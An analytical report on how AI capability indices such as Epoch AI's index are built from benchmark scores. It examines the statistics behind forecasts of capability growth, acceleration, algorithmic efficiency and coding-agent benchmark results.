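On the logit scale, the middle model is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. The new model is 1 unit above the hard benchmark's difficulty, which makes it 4 units more capable than the old model, although the two never took the same test. This estimate depends entirely on the middle model. If it had scored 38% on the hard benchmark, perhaps with a better prompt, the gap between the old and new models would shrink to 3.5 units.

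In practice the slopes are unknown too, and many models overlap. Ho and colleagues found the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping every model with three scores or fewer. About four fifths of the table's cells were still empty, and they had only about five scores for each number they estimated.

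The scores alone don't determine the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the pronoun test, to 0 and its slope to 1. One unit of capability is then one logit on WinoGrande, so a model at 0 should score 50% on it and a model at 1 should score 73%. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the results little.

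### Where the scores come from

Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself, with a consistent setup for each. These were FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and two other mathematics tests. It took scores for the rest, including MMLU, from outside sources, which generally did not test all models in the same way. The researchers kept each model's highest score across settings, which favours models tested in many settings.

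The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks. According to *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' own figures for the other 14. Nearly all of those 14 are older tests, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so selective reporting by developers is most likely to distort the lower part of the scale, where the 2023 models are. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick scores, but says its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce the effect because their results are reported regardless of outcome.

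Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers' attention to a benchmark inflates scores on it. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared 9 that at least one leading developer had reported with 10 that none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two to three months of progress at the rate the paper estimates. The difference was not statistically significant, since between 10% and 37% of random splits, depending on the anchor, produced a gap at least that large.

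With only 19 benchmarks, this test could easily miss a modest effect. It also compares benchmarks rather than sources, so it would not reveal a case where a developer usually reports a benchmark but withholds one bad result.

### What a better harness does to a capability score

Suppose that a benchmark has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1, and that a model's capability is 2. The exponent is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, which gives a score of 88%. Another evaluator then tests the same model with a better harness and gets 93%. If this were the model's only benchmark, its estimated capability would become

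$$C = D + \frac{\text{logit}(0.93)}{\alpha} \approx 1 + \frac{2.6}{2} = 2.3$$

The rise of 0.3 units equals about half a year of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year. An improvement from 50% to 55% on the same benchmark would add only 0.1 units, or about two months.

The error has less effect when the model has also been tested on other benchmarks. If the model had scored 88% on each of four identical benchmarks, raising one score to 93% would add about 0.06 units to its estimated capability. If the other three benchmarks were harder, with a difficulty of 2 and a score of 50% on each, the same change would add only about 0.01. Near the ceiling, the predicted score hardly changes with capability, so the least-squares fit leaves most of the extra 5 points as residual error and relies on the benchmarks in the middle of their range.

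This protection fails when one change raises many scores at once, as a higher reasoning effort might. If four scores of 50% all rise to 55%, the estimate rises by the full 0.1 units, and it would rise as much with more benchmarks if their scores all rose the same way. A harness that helps every model equally on one benchmark does little harm, because it mostly lowers that benchmark's estimated difficulty. The trend becomes too steep when newer models get better harnesses and nobody retests the older ones.

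### The trend and the forecast for October 2028

To measure progress, Ho and colleagues used only the models that set a new capability record when they came out. Between 2023 and 2025 the record rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). The original GPT-4 scores 1.60.

The interval measures how well a straight line fits the records, given the chosen data. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64, about the same range. Including the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the slope to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the original one. The choice of starting year therefore matters as much as the uncertainty in the published interval. Ho and colleagues had a good reason to start in 2023, since few earlier models share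 enough benchmarks, but a forecaster who preferred the longer history would predict slower progress.

Extending the line by three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. To make this number easier to interpret, the researchers converted it into a time horizon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, defines this as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. From the models that had both measures, Ho and colleagues estimated

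$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The reported forecast is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks. The formula seems to give minutes, since its result for GPT-5 is 181, a plausible three hours. At 4.5 units, the value in the paper's appendix, it gives about 167,000 minutes, or 2,800 hours, which is 17 weeks of 168 hours each. Job lengths are usually described in 40-hour working weeks, and by that measure the forecast would be about 70 weeks.

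The exponential also magnifies small errors. Using 4.5 instead of 4.4 lengthens the horizon by 45%. The interval for the yearly slope alone spreads the 2028 horizon by a factor of 11, which is about the width of the published interval. The published interval therefore includes little allowance for error in the conversion formula, even though the forecast applies that formula more than nine doublings beyond GPT-5.

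For the back-test, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the record scores up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The line ended slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen about the worst cut-off date for the forecast. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering, and every model that set a record after the cut-off was of this type.

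A miss this small on such a date supports the method, but the test covers one year and the forecast covers three. A strict back-test would also recalculate every capability score using only the results available in September 2024, because later results can change the scores of older models. A forecast based on the long series, which includes data from before 2023, would have fallen further short.

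### The index in 2026

The published index uses larger numbers than the paper, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper, these models score 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 index points. The forecast of 0.55 units a year therefore equals about 13 points, with an interval of 11 to 16. Epoch AI now estimates that the frontier has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 to about 165 two years later.

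The forecast has held up well so far, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy because the paper's data already covered more than half of those two years, up to November 2025. Epoch AI has also changed the benchmarks and the fitting method since the forecast.

The current method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The paper's error bars showed how far a capability score could move before the fit became 5% worse, which does not correspond to any stated probability. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents better-justified uncertainty estimates as a main benefit of the change. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 now scores 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. The two models that fix the scale have no interval, so every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

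These intervals don't cover changes to the data and the method. In the data that Epoch AI published around the index's launch, o3 at high effort scored 144.3, almost 6 points behind GPT-5. The gap is now about 3 points. Part of this change may come from combining results across effort settings.

A forecaster can also use the equation to convert an expected index value into a benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) with a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) with a slope of 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that is about 11 months for ARC-AGI and two and a half years for WeirdML.

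Such forecasts are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because most models score near zero on them. If so, the forecast dates for progress on them would be too late.

### One number for many skills

A single capability score can't show that one model is better at coding and another at mathematics. The table uses Epoch AI's launch data to show how much this matters. It lists every model with an index within 0.7 points of 140 and a score on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

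| Model and setting | Index | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 mini | 140.1 | 78% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 140.5 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025) | 139.4 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (with reasoning) | 140.2 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (with reasoning) | 140.6 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 139.7 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4 (with reasoning) | 139.9 | 60% |

Models with almost equal index scores differ by up to 18 points on this test. Some of the spread is noise, but Ho and colleagues also found patterns by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their equation predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

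Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had examined essentially the same data with principal component analysis, a method for finding the few dimensions that explain most of the variation in a table. The strongest dimension was close to general capability. The second combined strength at coding with weakness at vision and mathematics, and he called it "Claudiness" because this profile was common among Claude models.

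The researchers reply that one number still predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71% of the variation on average. When they repeatedly hid a random tenth of the scores and predicted them, the typical error was about 10 points. That is accurate enough to place a model roughly, but a forecaster interested in one benchmark may do better by extending that benchmark's own trend, as the researchers suggest.

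Researchers disagree on how many dimensions there are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two worked best for BenchPress. The *ADELE technical blog* lists other studies that found one, two or three, and attributes the disagreement partly to the changing set of models that researchers analyse. If the number depends on which models are analysed, a new generation of models could also change what the general score measures.

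Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 for the cybersecurity index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. "General capability" here means capability on the kinds of tests in the general index, so a forecast of that index is weak evidence about skills that few of those tests cover.

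### Averages instead of answers

The statistical model comes from educational testing, where it normally uses each student's answer to each question. Ho and colleagues used only each AI model's average score per benchmark, because the individual answers are often unavailable. An average over MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions therefore counts as one observation, and so does an average over a few dozen problems. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any new data.

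The Bayesian version fixes part of this by estimating a separate noise level σ_b for each benchmark. If the expected score is μ, the model assumes a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

This has the same form as the usual standard error of a score, with 2σ_b in place of 1/√n. A σ_b of 0.1 gives a typical deviation of 10 points at an expected score of 50% and 6 points at 90%. A benchmark with erratic results now has less influence on the capability scores.

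Splitting a benchmark would still increase its influence, because the method treats deviations on different benchmarks as independent. The current list contains two versions of ARC-AGI, two of the computer-use test OSWorld and several parts of FrontierMath. A model that does better than expected on one version or part would probably do so on the related ones too, so counting them as separate evidence makes the model's interval too narrow.

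### Whether the scale has a natural unit

Even a perfect fit would not establish what one unit of capability means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a good y-axis. To say that progress is steady, or that one advance was twice as large as another, an analyst needs a scale on which equal distances mean equal improvements, such as degrees Celsius for temperature. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

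A change of scale makes the problem clear. Define a new capability score K = e^C and a new difficulty H = e^D. The original equation then becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{K}{H}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where p is the predicted score. Every prediction is exactly the same as before, so no benchmark result can favour C over K. But a rise in C of 0.55 units a year is a rise in K of 73% a year. The same scores show linear progress on one scale and exponential progress on the other.

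The relative size of two advances also depends on the scale. In the paper's longer series, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 have capabilities of 1.01, 1.62 and 2.61, and the researchers note that the second jump was a little less than twice as large as the first. The second jump is almost four times as large on the scale of K, and the two jumps are about equal on the scale of ln C.

Epoch AI calls the index linear and says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though other things people care about need not rise linearly with it. Lewis replies that this linearity comes from the choice of a logistic S-curve. The researchers' own checks support him. When they replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it predicted held-out scores about as well. On the S-curve, going from 88% to 93% takes about three times as much added capability as going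 from 50% to 55%, while on the straight line both gains take the same amount.

Lewis considers the exact curve a fairly minor problem, since the broad picture stays the same. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. He worries more about the choice of benchmarks. People design new tests to separate the current leading models, so the set of benchmarks changes along with the models. If many new tests reward step-by-step reasoning just when developers train for it, the index will rise faster, even if progress in other skills continues at the same rate.

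The best evidence that the index's unit is meaningful is its link to METR's time horizons, which are measured in minutes. Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion formula to about 60% of the models that had both scores and tested it on the rest. The capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% across 18 single benchmarks. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to capture something that most single benchmarks miss.

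That result comes from few models. Judging from the paper's footnotes, about 26 had both measures, which leaves roughly ten for the test. Both measures also rose through the period, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will correlate strongly. A harder test would be to remove the time trend and check whether models with unusually high capability scores for their release date also have unusually long time horizons.

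The fit also doesn't settle which scale is the natural one, because it relates capability to the logarithm of time. If minutes are the right unit, capability is growing exponentially and the index obscures this. Lewis doubts that minutes are the right unit. METR's 50% horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6, so if minutes measured capability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. He also notes that METR fits nearly the same kind of S-curve to its tasks, so the two measures may agree partly because they share a method.

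The dispute matters less for forecasts of benchmark scores. "The best model will pass 80% on this benchmark in 2028" means the same thing whether the forecaster uses C or K, as long as the trend is converted too. Assuming that progress will follow a straight line is risky, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. The main reason to assume a straight line on the index's scale is that record scores have followed one for a few years. The index alone can't support claims about how large an advance was or how it compares with an earlier one.

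Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks it uses to calculate the index, so some agreement between the two is now built in. This makes new data less useful for checking the link between them, and an independent check would have to recalculate the index without the time horizons.

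## Two further claims from the same scores: acceleration and algorithmic efficiency

Researchers have also used capability scores to judge whether AI progress has sped up and to estimate how quickly developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The first calculation requires a ratio of two slopes and the second requires an exponential of a ratio, so modest errors in the scores can become large errors in the results.

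### Testing for a bend in the trend

When several benchmarks saturate in quick succession, progress may have accelerated, or the benchmarks may just have been easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore looks for acceleration in the capability scores of record-setting models. The test fits a line with one bend, called the breakpoint, to these scores over time and places the bend at the date that gives the best fit. Ho and colleagues counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was more than twice the slope before it.

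They first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. A typical run had 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. Each model got scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and they discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. When they doubled the pace of progress for all models, with moderate noise, the test detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

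If the rate of progress doubles from the usual 0.55 units a year, the record is only 0.14 units above the old trend after three months. A change in evaluation setup that raises many of a model's scores from 50% to 55% can add 0.1 units at once. The experiment simulated noise independently for each model, so it doesn't show how well the test would work if such a change affected a whole generation of models.

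The test also raises many false alarms. On simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a real doubling occurred in 20 of 100 periods and the test detected all 20, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 at the average rate, so only about 40% of its alarms would be real. The researchers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

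On the real scores from 2023 onwards, the best-fitting bend was in April 2024, though a figure caption gives March. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This is just below the paper's threshold of 2, so the test did not detect an acceleration. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. The threshold is arbitrary, and a ratio of 2.05 would have been barely stronger evidence of acceleration.

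### What the firmer claim rests on

A later analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, is much less tentative. It uses data up to December 2025 and reports a "90% acceleration in April 2024". The fitted slopes are 8.3 index points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85, so the increase is closer to 85%. That is slightly smaller than the increase in the original paper, so a larger change can't explain the firmer wording.

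What Epoch AI added was a comparison with a single straight line. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison has to penalise its extra constants. Two common measures do this:

$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\frac{RSS}{n} + 2q, \qquad \text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{RSS}{n} + q\ln n$$

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and q is the number of constants. Lower values are better. The straight line has two constants and the bent line has four, including the date of the bend. For 17 record-setting models, adding the bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which implies that it reduced the squared error by about 42%. Epoch AI converts the AIC difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the bend.

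The AIC penalises complicated models too little when there are few data points. The standard correction adds 2q(q+1)/(n−q−1), which cuts the evidence ratio to about 4 to 1. In Epoch AI's 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, the bent line had the better AIC in 90% and the better BIC in about 80%. So the evidence favours a bend, but not overwhelmingly.

The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and its interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Much of the uncertainty comes from the slope before the bend. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the bend's fitted date of 8 April 2024. Four of those six came out within about three months, from Gopher in December 2021 to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The scores of these four range from 104 to 119, which is far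 more than three months of progress at any plausible rate, so the spread mostly reflects differences between developers and errors in the scores.

Removing the first three of these models from Epoch AI's published scores starts the series three months later. Refitting the line with the bend on the same date then gives slopes of about 4.5 points a year before the bend and 16 after it. The ratio of the two slopes almost doubles, from 1.85 to 3.6, which is outside the published interval. GPT-4, another early record-setter, has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and those 18 points equal more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

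Epoch AI has also pointed out that real accelerations may be gradual, in which case a single bend is the wrong shape. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares eight shapes, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It back-tests each shape by predicting the next six months of scores, then adding one observation and predicting again. Success in this test is stronger evidence for a shape than a good fit to past data.

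The report applies the procedure to four measures: the general index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and one built from WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first three showed acceleration. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described these three most accurately. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI does not give a precise rate.

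WeirdML showed no acceleration, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate mainly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers. These measures also overlap, because the general index includes most of the mathematics tests. Their agreement is good evidence that scores on such tasks accelerated, but weaker evidence that other skills did.

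The two-line shape also depends on hindsight. Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models from others after it knew how well they had done, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line.

Epoch AI's September 2026 rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models is close to the 15.5 that the earlier analysis found after the bend. Both figures fit a single speed-up followed by a steady pace, with no sign of further acceleration. The rate of 14 is 2.3 times the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, but that ratio compares two kinds of model and doesn't measure how much progress sped up in 2024.

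### From capability scores to training compute

The second question is how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts from the assumption that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

C is a model's capability score and F its training compute. The slope k is the gain in capability when compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The constant b stands for the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms give a higher capability for the same compute. Solving for compute gives

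$$F = e^{(C-b)/k}$$

If b rises by Δb over a year while C stays the same, the compute needed falls by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta b/k}$$

The researchers estimated k from groups of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, so that differences in capability came mainly from compute. They had enough data for three families of Meta's open models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They then used this value to calculate b for other models, and found that among record-setters b had risen by 0.297 a year. The result is

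$$e^{0.297/0.168} = e^{1.77} \approx 6$$

A model that needed a certain amount of compute one year would need about a sixth as much the next. With compute held fixed, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units of capability a year.

However, the results differ greatly across the three families. The table shows the paper's rounded inputs, the result calculated from them with the formula, and the result the researchers report.

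| Family | k | Δb per year | Formula with rounded inputs | Reported result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5.3× | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 3.7× | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 28× | 20× | 7–50× |

Together, the intervals run from no improvement to a 50-fold fall in compute each year. Rounding also affects the result in the last row. Inputs of 0.395 and 0.124 would round to the printed values but give 24. The researchers appear to round their results to one significant figure, which would turn 24 into 20.

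A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It is the denominator of the exponent, and it also raises Δb, because any capability that compute doesn't explain counts as better algorithms. Since b = C − k ln F, the formula can also be written as

$$e^{\Delta b/k} = \frac{e^{\Delta C/k}}{\text{yearly growth factor of compute}}$$

Suppose that capability rises by 0.55 units a year and the compute of record-setting models grows fourfold. The compute required for a given capability then falls about 4-fold a year if k is 0.20 and about 24-fold if k is 0.12, so a 40% reduction in k makes the estimated fall six times as large.

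Four models are few for estimating a slope, and their capability scores are uncertain. In Epoch AI's later index, the interval for LLaMA-7B is 65.6 to 100.6. The interval for LLaMA-65B, which has more than nine times as many parameters, is 89.8 to 113.6. These intervals overlap, although errors that affect both models equally would cancel in the slope. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result than of the others, but they found no strong reason to exclude it.

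They also tried other methods on the same collection of scores.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from all models together, record-setters in capability | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| k from all models together, models with the highest b so far | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| k from the three families, record-setters in capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from the three families, models with the highest b so far | 9× | 3–40× |
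| Compute of successive models with similar capability | about 10× (median) | 2–400× |
| Regression of capability on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |

The first two estimates are probably too low. Newer models generally have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting one line to all of them attributes some of the gain from algorithms to compute and makes k too large. For the same reason, the two effects are hard to separate in the regression in the last row. The central estimates differ by a factor of seven, and the narrow interval in the second row contains none of the four below it.

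The algorithmic efficiency estimate avoids one weakness of the acceleration claim. It is a ratio of two amounts of compute, so it has a clear meaning even if one unit of capability does not. If all capability scores were twice as large, Δb and k would both double and the estimate would stay the same.

### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, arrived at higher estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, covers models from 2023 to 2025. It takes the previous standard figure from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. That paper considered only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of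 training.

MIRI's method does not use k. It sets thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median across thresholds is a 16-fold fall in compute each year. A weighted average of the logarithms, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives a 57-fold fall, which the author rounds up to 60 in the title.

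Estimates for individual thresholds range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The highest comes from the 45-point threshold, where the trend is based on six models from a seven-month period. Leaving it out lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the number in the title depends heavily on that threshold. The median is a better summary because a single extreme value hardly changes it. MIRI's overall estimate, which also takes other research into account, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

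Ho and colleagues used much the same method for the fifth row of the table above and got a median of about 10, so the two analyses are fairly close when their methods match. Ho and colleagues put this method in an appendix because they had too little data to trust it. MIRI replies that Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate uses even less data, since it relies on just 12 LLaMA models for k. Both criticisms are fair, because the preferred method estimates a slope from a few models and the appendix method relies on a few models at each threshold.

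Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments that the wide spread showed the method was unreliable. He also suspected that the result was due to two models known for inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When MIRI removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that part of his criticism. He still considered the estimates too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and partly because reasoning models use more compute when answering, which training compute doesn't include. But he agreed that 3-fold was too low for what MIRI was measuring.

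MIRI was measuring catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some developer has reached it. Frontier progress is the extent to which better algorithms help a developer reach a capability that nobody has reached before. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well older methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave them.

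Catch-up can be faster because later developers can learn from the first model or train on its output. Training a small model to imitate a larger one is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model it imitated while using about 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so this looks like a 30-fold gain in efficiency. MIRI includes distilled models because later developers can use distillation to catch up. Ho and colleagues exclude them from their main estimate, as far as public information allows.

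The figures of 3, 6 and 16 to 60 differ in period, training stage, method and treatment of distillation, so they do not show that algorithmic progress sped up from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review by one of the researchers behind the two lower estimates, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but notes that several approaches all point to several-fold progress a year.

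The review also questions whether there is a single yearly rate. The formula assumes that better algorithms raise b and leave k unchanged, which would save the same proportion of compute for small and large models. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If savings keep growing with scale, some of the measured progress in algorithms comes from developers using old ideas in larger models. These experiments used far less compute than current models do, so Epoch AI treats the result as suggestive. Better training data may explain much of the remaining measured progress, in which case the term "algorithmic progress" is partly inaccurate.

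Catch-up estimates are relevant to forecasting when a smaller company could train a model as capable as today's best. They are a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing, because the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from.

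## A dated forecast for coding agents and its outcome

A forecast that names a benchmark, a date and a score is easier to check than a claim about acceleration or efficiency, which depends on a true slope that nobody can observe. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published several such forecasts for the start of 2026 in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They aimed to predict the performance of the best agent available at a given time, whereas earlier work had often predicted that of the average model.

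### Six ways to get from a date to a score

The researchers compared six methods. Two fit an S-shaped curve directly to benchmark scores, one using training compute as the input and the other using release date. The other four work in two steps. They use a straight line to predict one of two general measures of capability from compute or date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score.

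One of the measures, called PC-1, is the first principal component of a table of models and benchmarks. It is a weighted sum of a model's scores,

$$\text{PC-1}_m = \sum_b w_b\,(s_{mb} - \bar{s}_b)$$

where s is the score of model m on benchmark b and s̄ is the benchmark's average. The weights w, whose squares add up to 1, are the ones that make PC-1 vary as much as possible between models. In earlier research, this one number captured about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores.

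The other measure is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. The ratings R determine the expected share of visitors' votes:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means that model A should win about 64% of the time.

For their main forecasts, the researchers chose the route from release date to Elo to benchmark score. If t is the date and p the score, the two steps are

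$$\text{Elo} = a + bt, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = c + d\cdot\text{Elo}$$

and together they give

$$\text{logit}(p) = (c + ad) + bd\,t$$

Like the one-step method, this gives a straight line in time on the logit scale, but it can use more data to estimate the slope. Forecasters can estimate b, the yearly rise in Elo, from leading models that nobody has run on the benchmark, and d, the conversion rate, from weaker models. But the method assumes that d stays constant. If developers start training models specifically for agent tasks, benchmark scores may rise faster than the Elo-based forecast.

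Pimpale and colleagues back-tested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They call their chosen method "competitive" in this test and say that data availability also influenced the choice. Release dates and Elo ratings are usually public, but developers of leading models often keep training compute secret, and PC-1 requires scores on a common set of benchmarks.

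The back-test used a leaderboard whose tests consist of questions and written instructions, while the forecasts were for agents that work through a task over many steps. A method could do well in the back-test and still forecast agents' rate of improvement poorly.

### What the researchers predicted and what happened

The forecasts cover three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. SWE-bench Verified tests programming. Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the performance of the starting code and 1 matches that of human experts.

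Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for ordinary and best agents. An ordinary agent is a leading model in a simple harness that nobody has tuned to the benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, the ordinary-agent forecast used the researchers' own runs of 17 models. The best-agent forecast used the highest published scores, so it is closer to a pure reanalysis of published results. RE-Bench had no published scores of this kind, so they forecast only ordinary agents for it.

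Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best published scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people about a year earlier.

| Benchmark | Ordinary agents, forecast | Best agents, forecast | Survey median | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
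| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The paper's introduction gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified instead of 54% and 87%, which hardly affects the result.

The forecast of 87% for the best agents was 6 points too high. That is a fairly small error for a year-ahead forecast, but assuming no further progress would have been nearly as accurate. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7% when it was announced in December 2024, 9 points below the actual result.

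On Cybench, the forecast for the best agents was 16 points too low. Random variation in the agents' answers is an unlikely explanation, since it would give a single run on 40 tasks a standard error of at most about 6 points. The survey respondents' forecasts were also too low. Epoch AI thinks one reason may be that many of them expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

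The RE-Bench score of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of the seven tasks. Even if it had scored zero on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, still above the forecast of 0.73. The true best score may have been higher, because Epoch AI's source had no results for some other leading models.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when agents would reach certain levels, with 95% intervals based on 10,000 random resamples of their data.

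| Level | Best agents | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | January 2028 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | June 2027 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | none | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The RE-Bench interval contains the outcome, but an interval almost eight years wide is hard to prove wrong. The SWE-bench interval was more informative. The best score was still 80.9% in late February 2026 and had passed 90% by September, so the forecast of March was probably right to within six months. Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) shows an estimate of 7 January 2026 from 15 forecasters on a public prediction site, which was further off than the paper's forecast.

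### Which agent counts as ordinary

The 80.9% is Claude Opus 4.5's score from its release by Anthropic in November 2025 (ITPro, *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the company averaged its results over five trials. The score is a reasonable choice for the best agent's result, although the official SWE-bench leaderboard also accepts more elaborate systems, including some that produce several solutions and review them.

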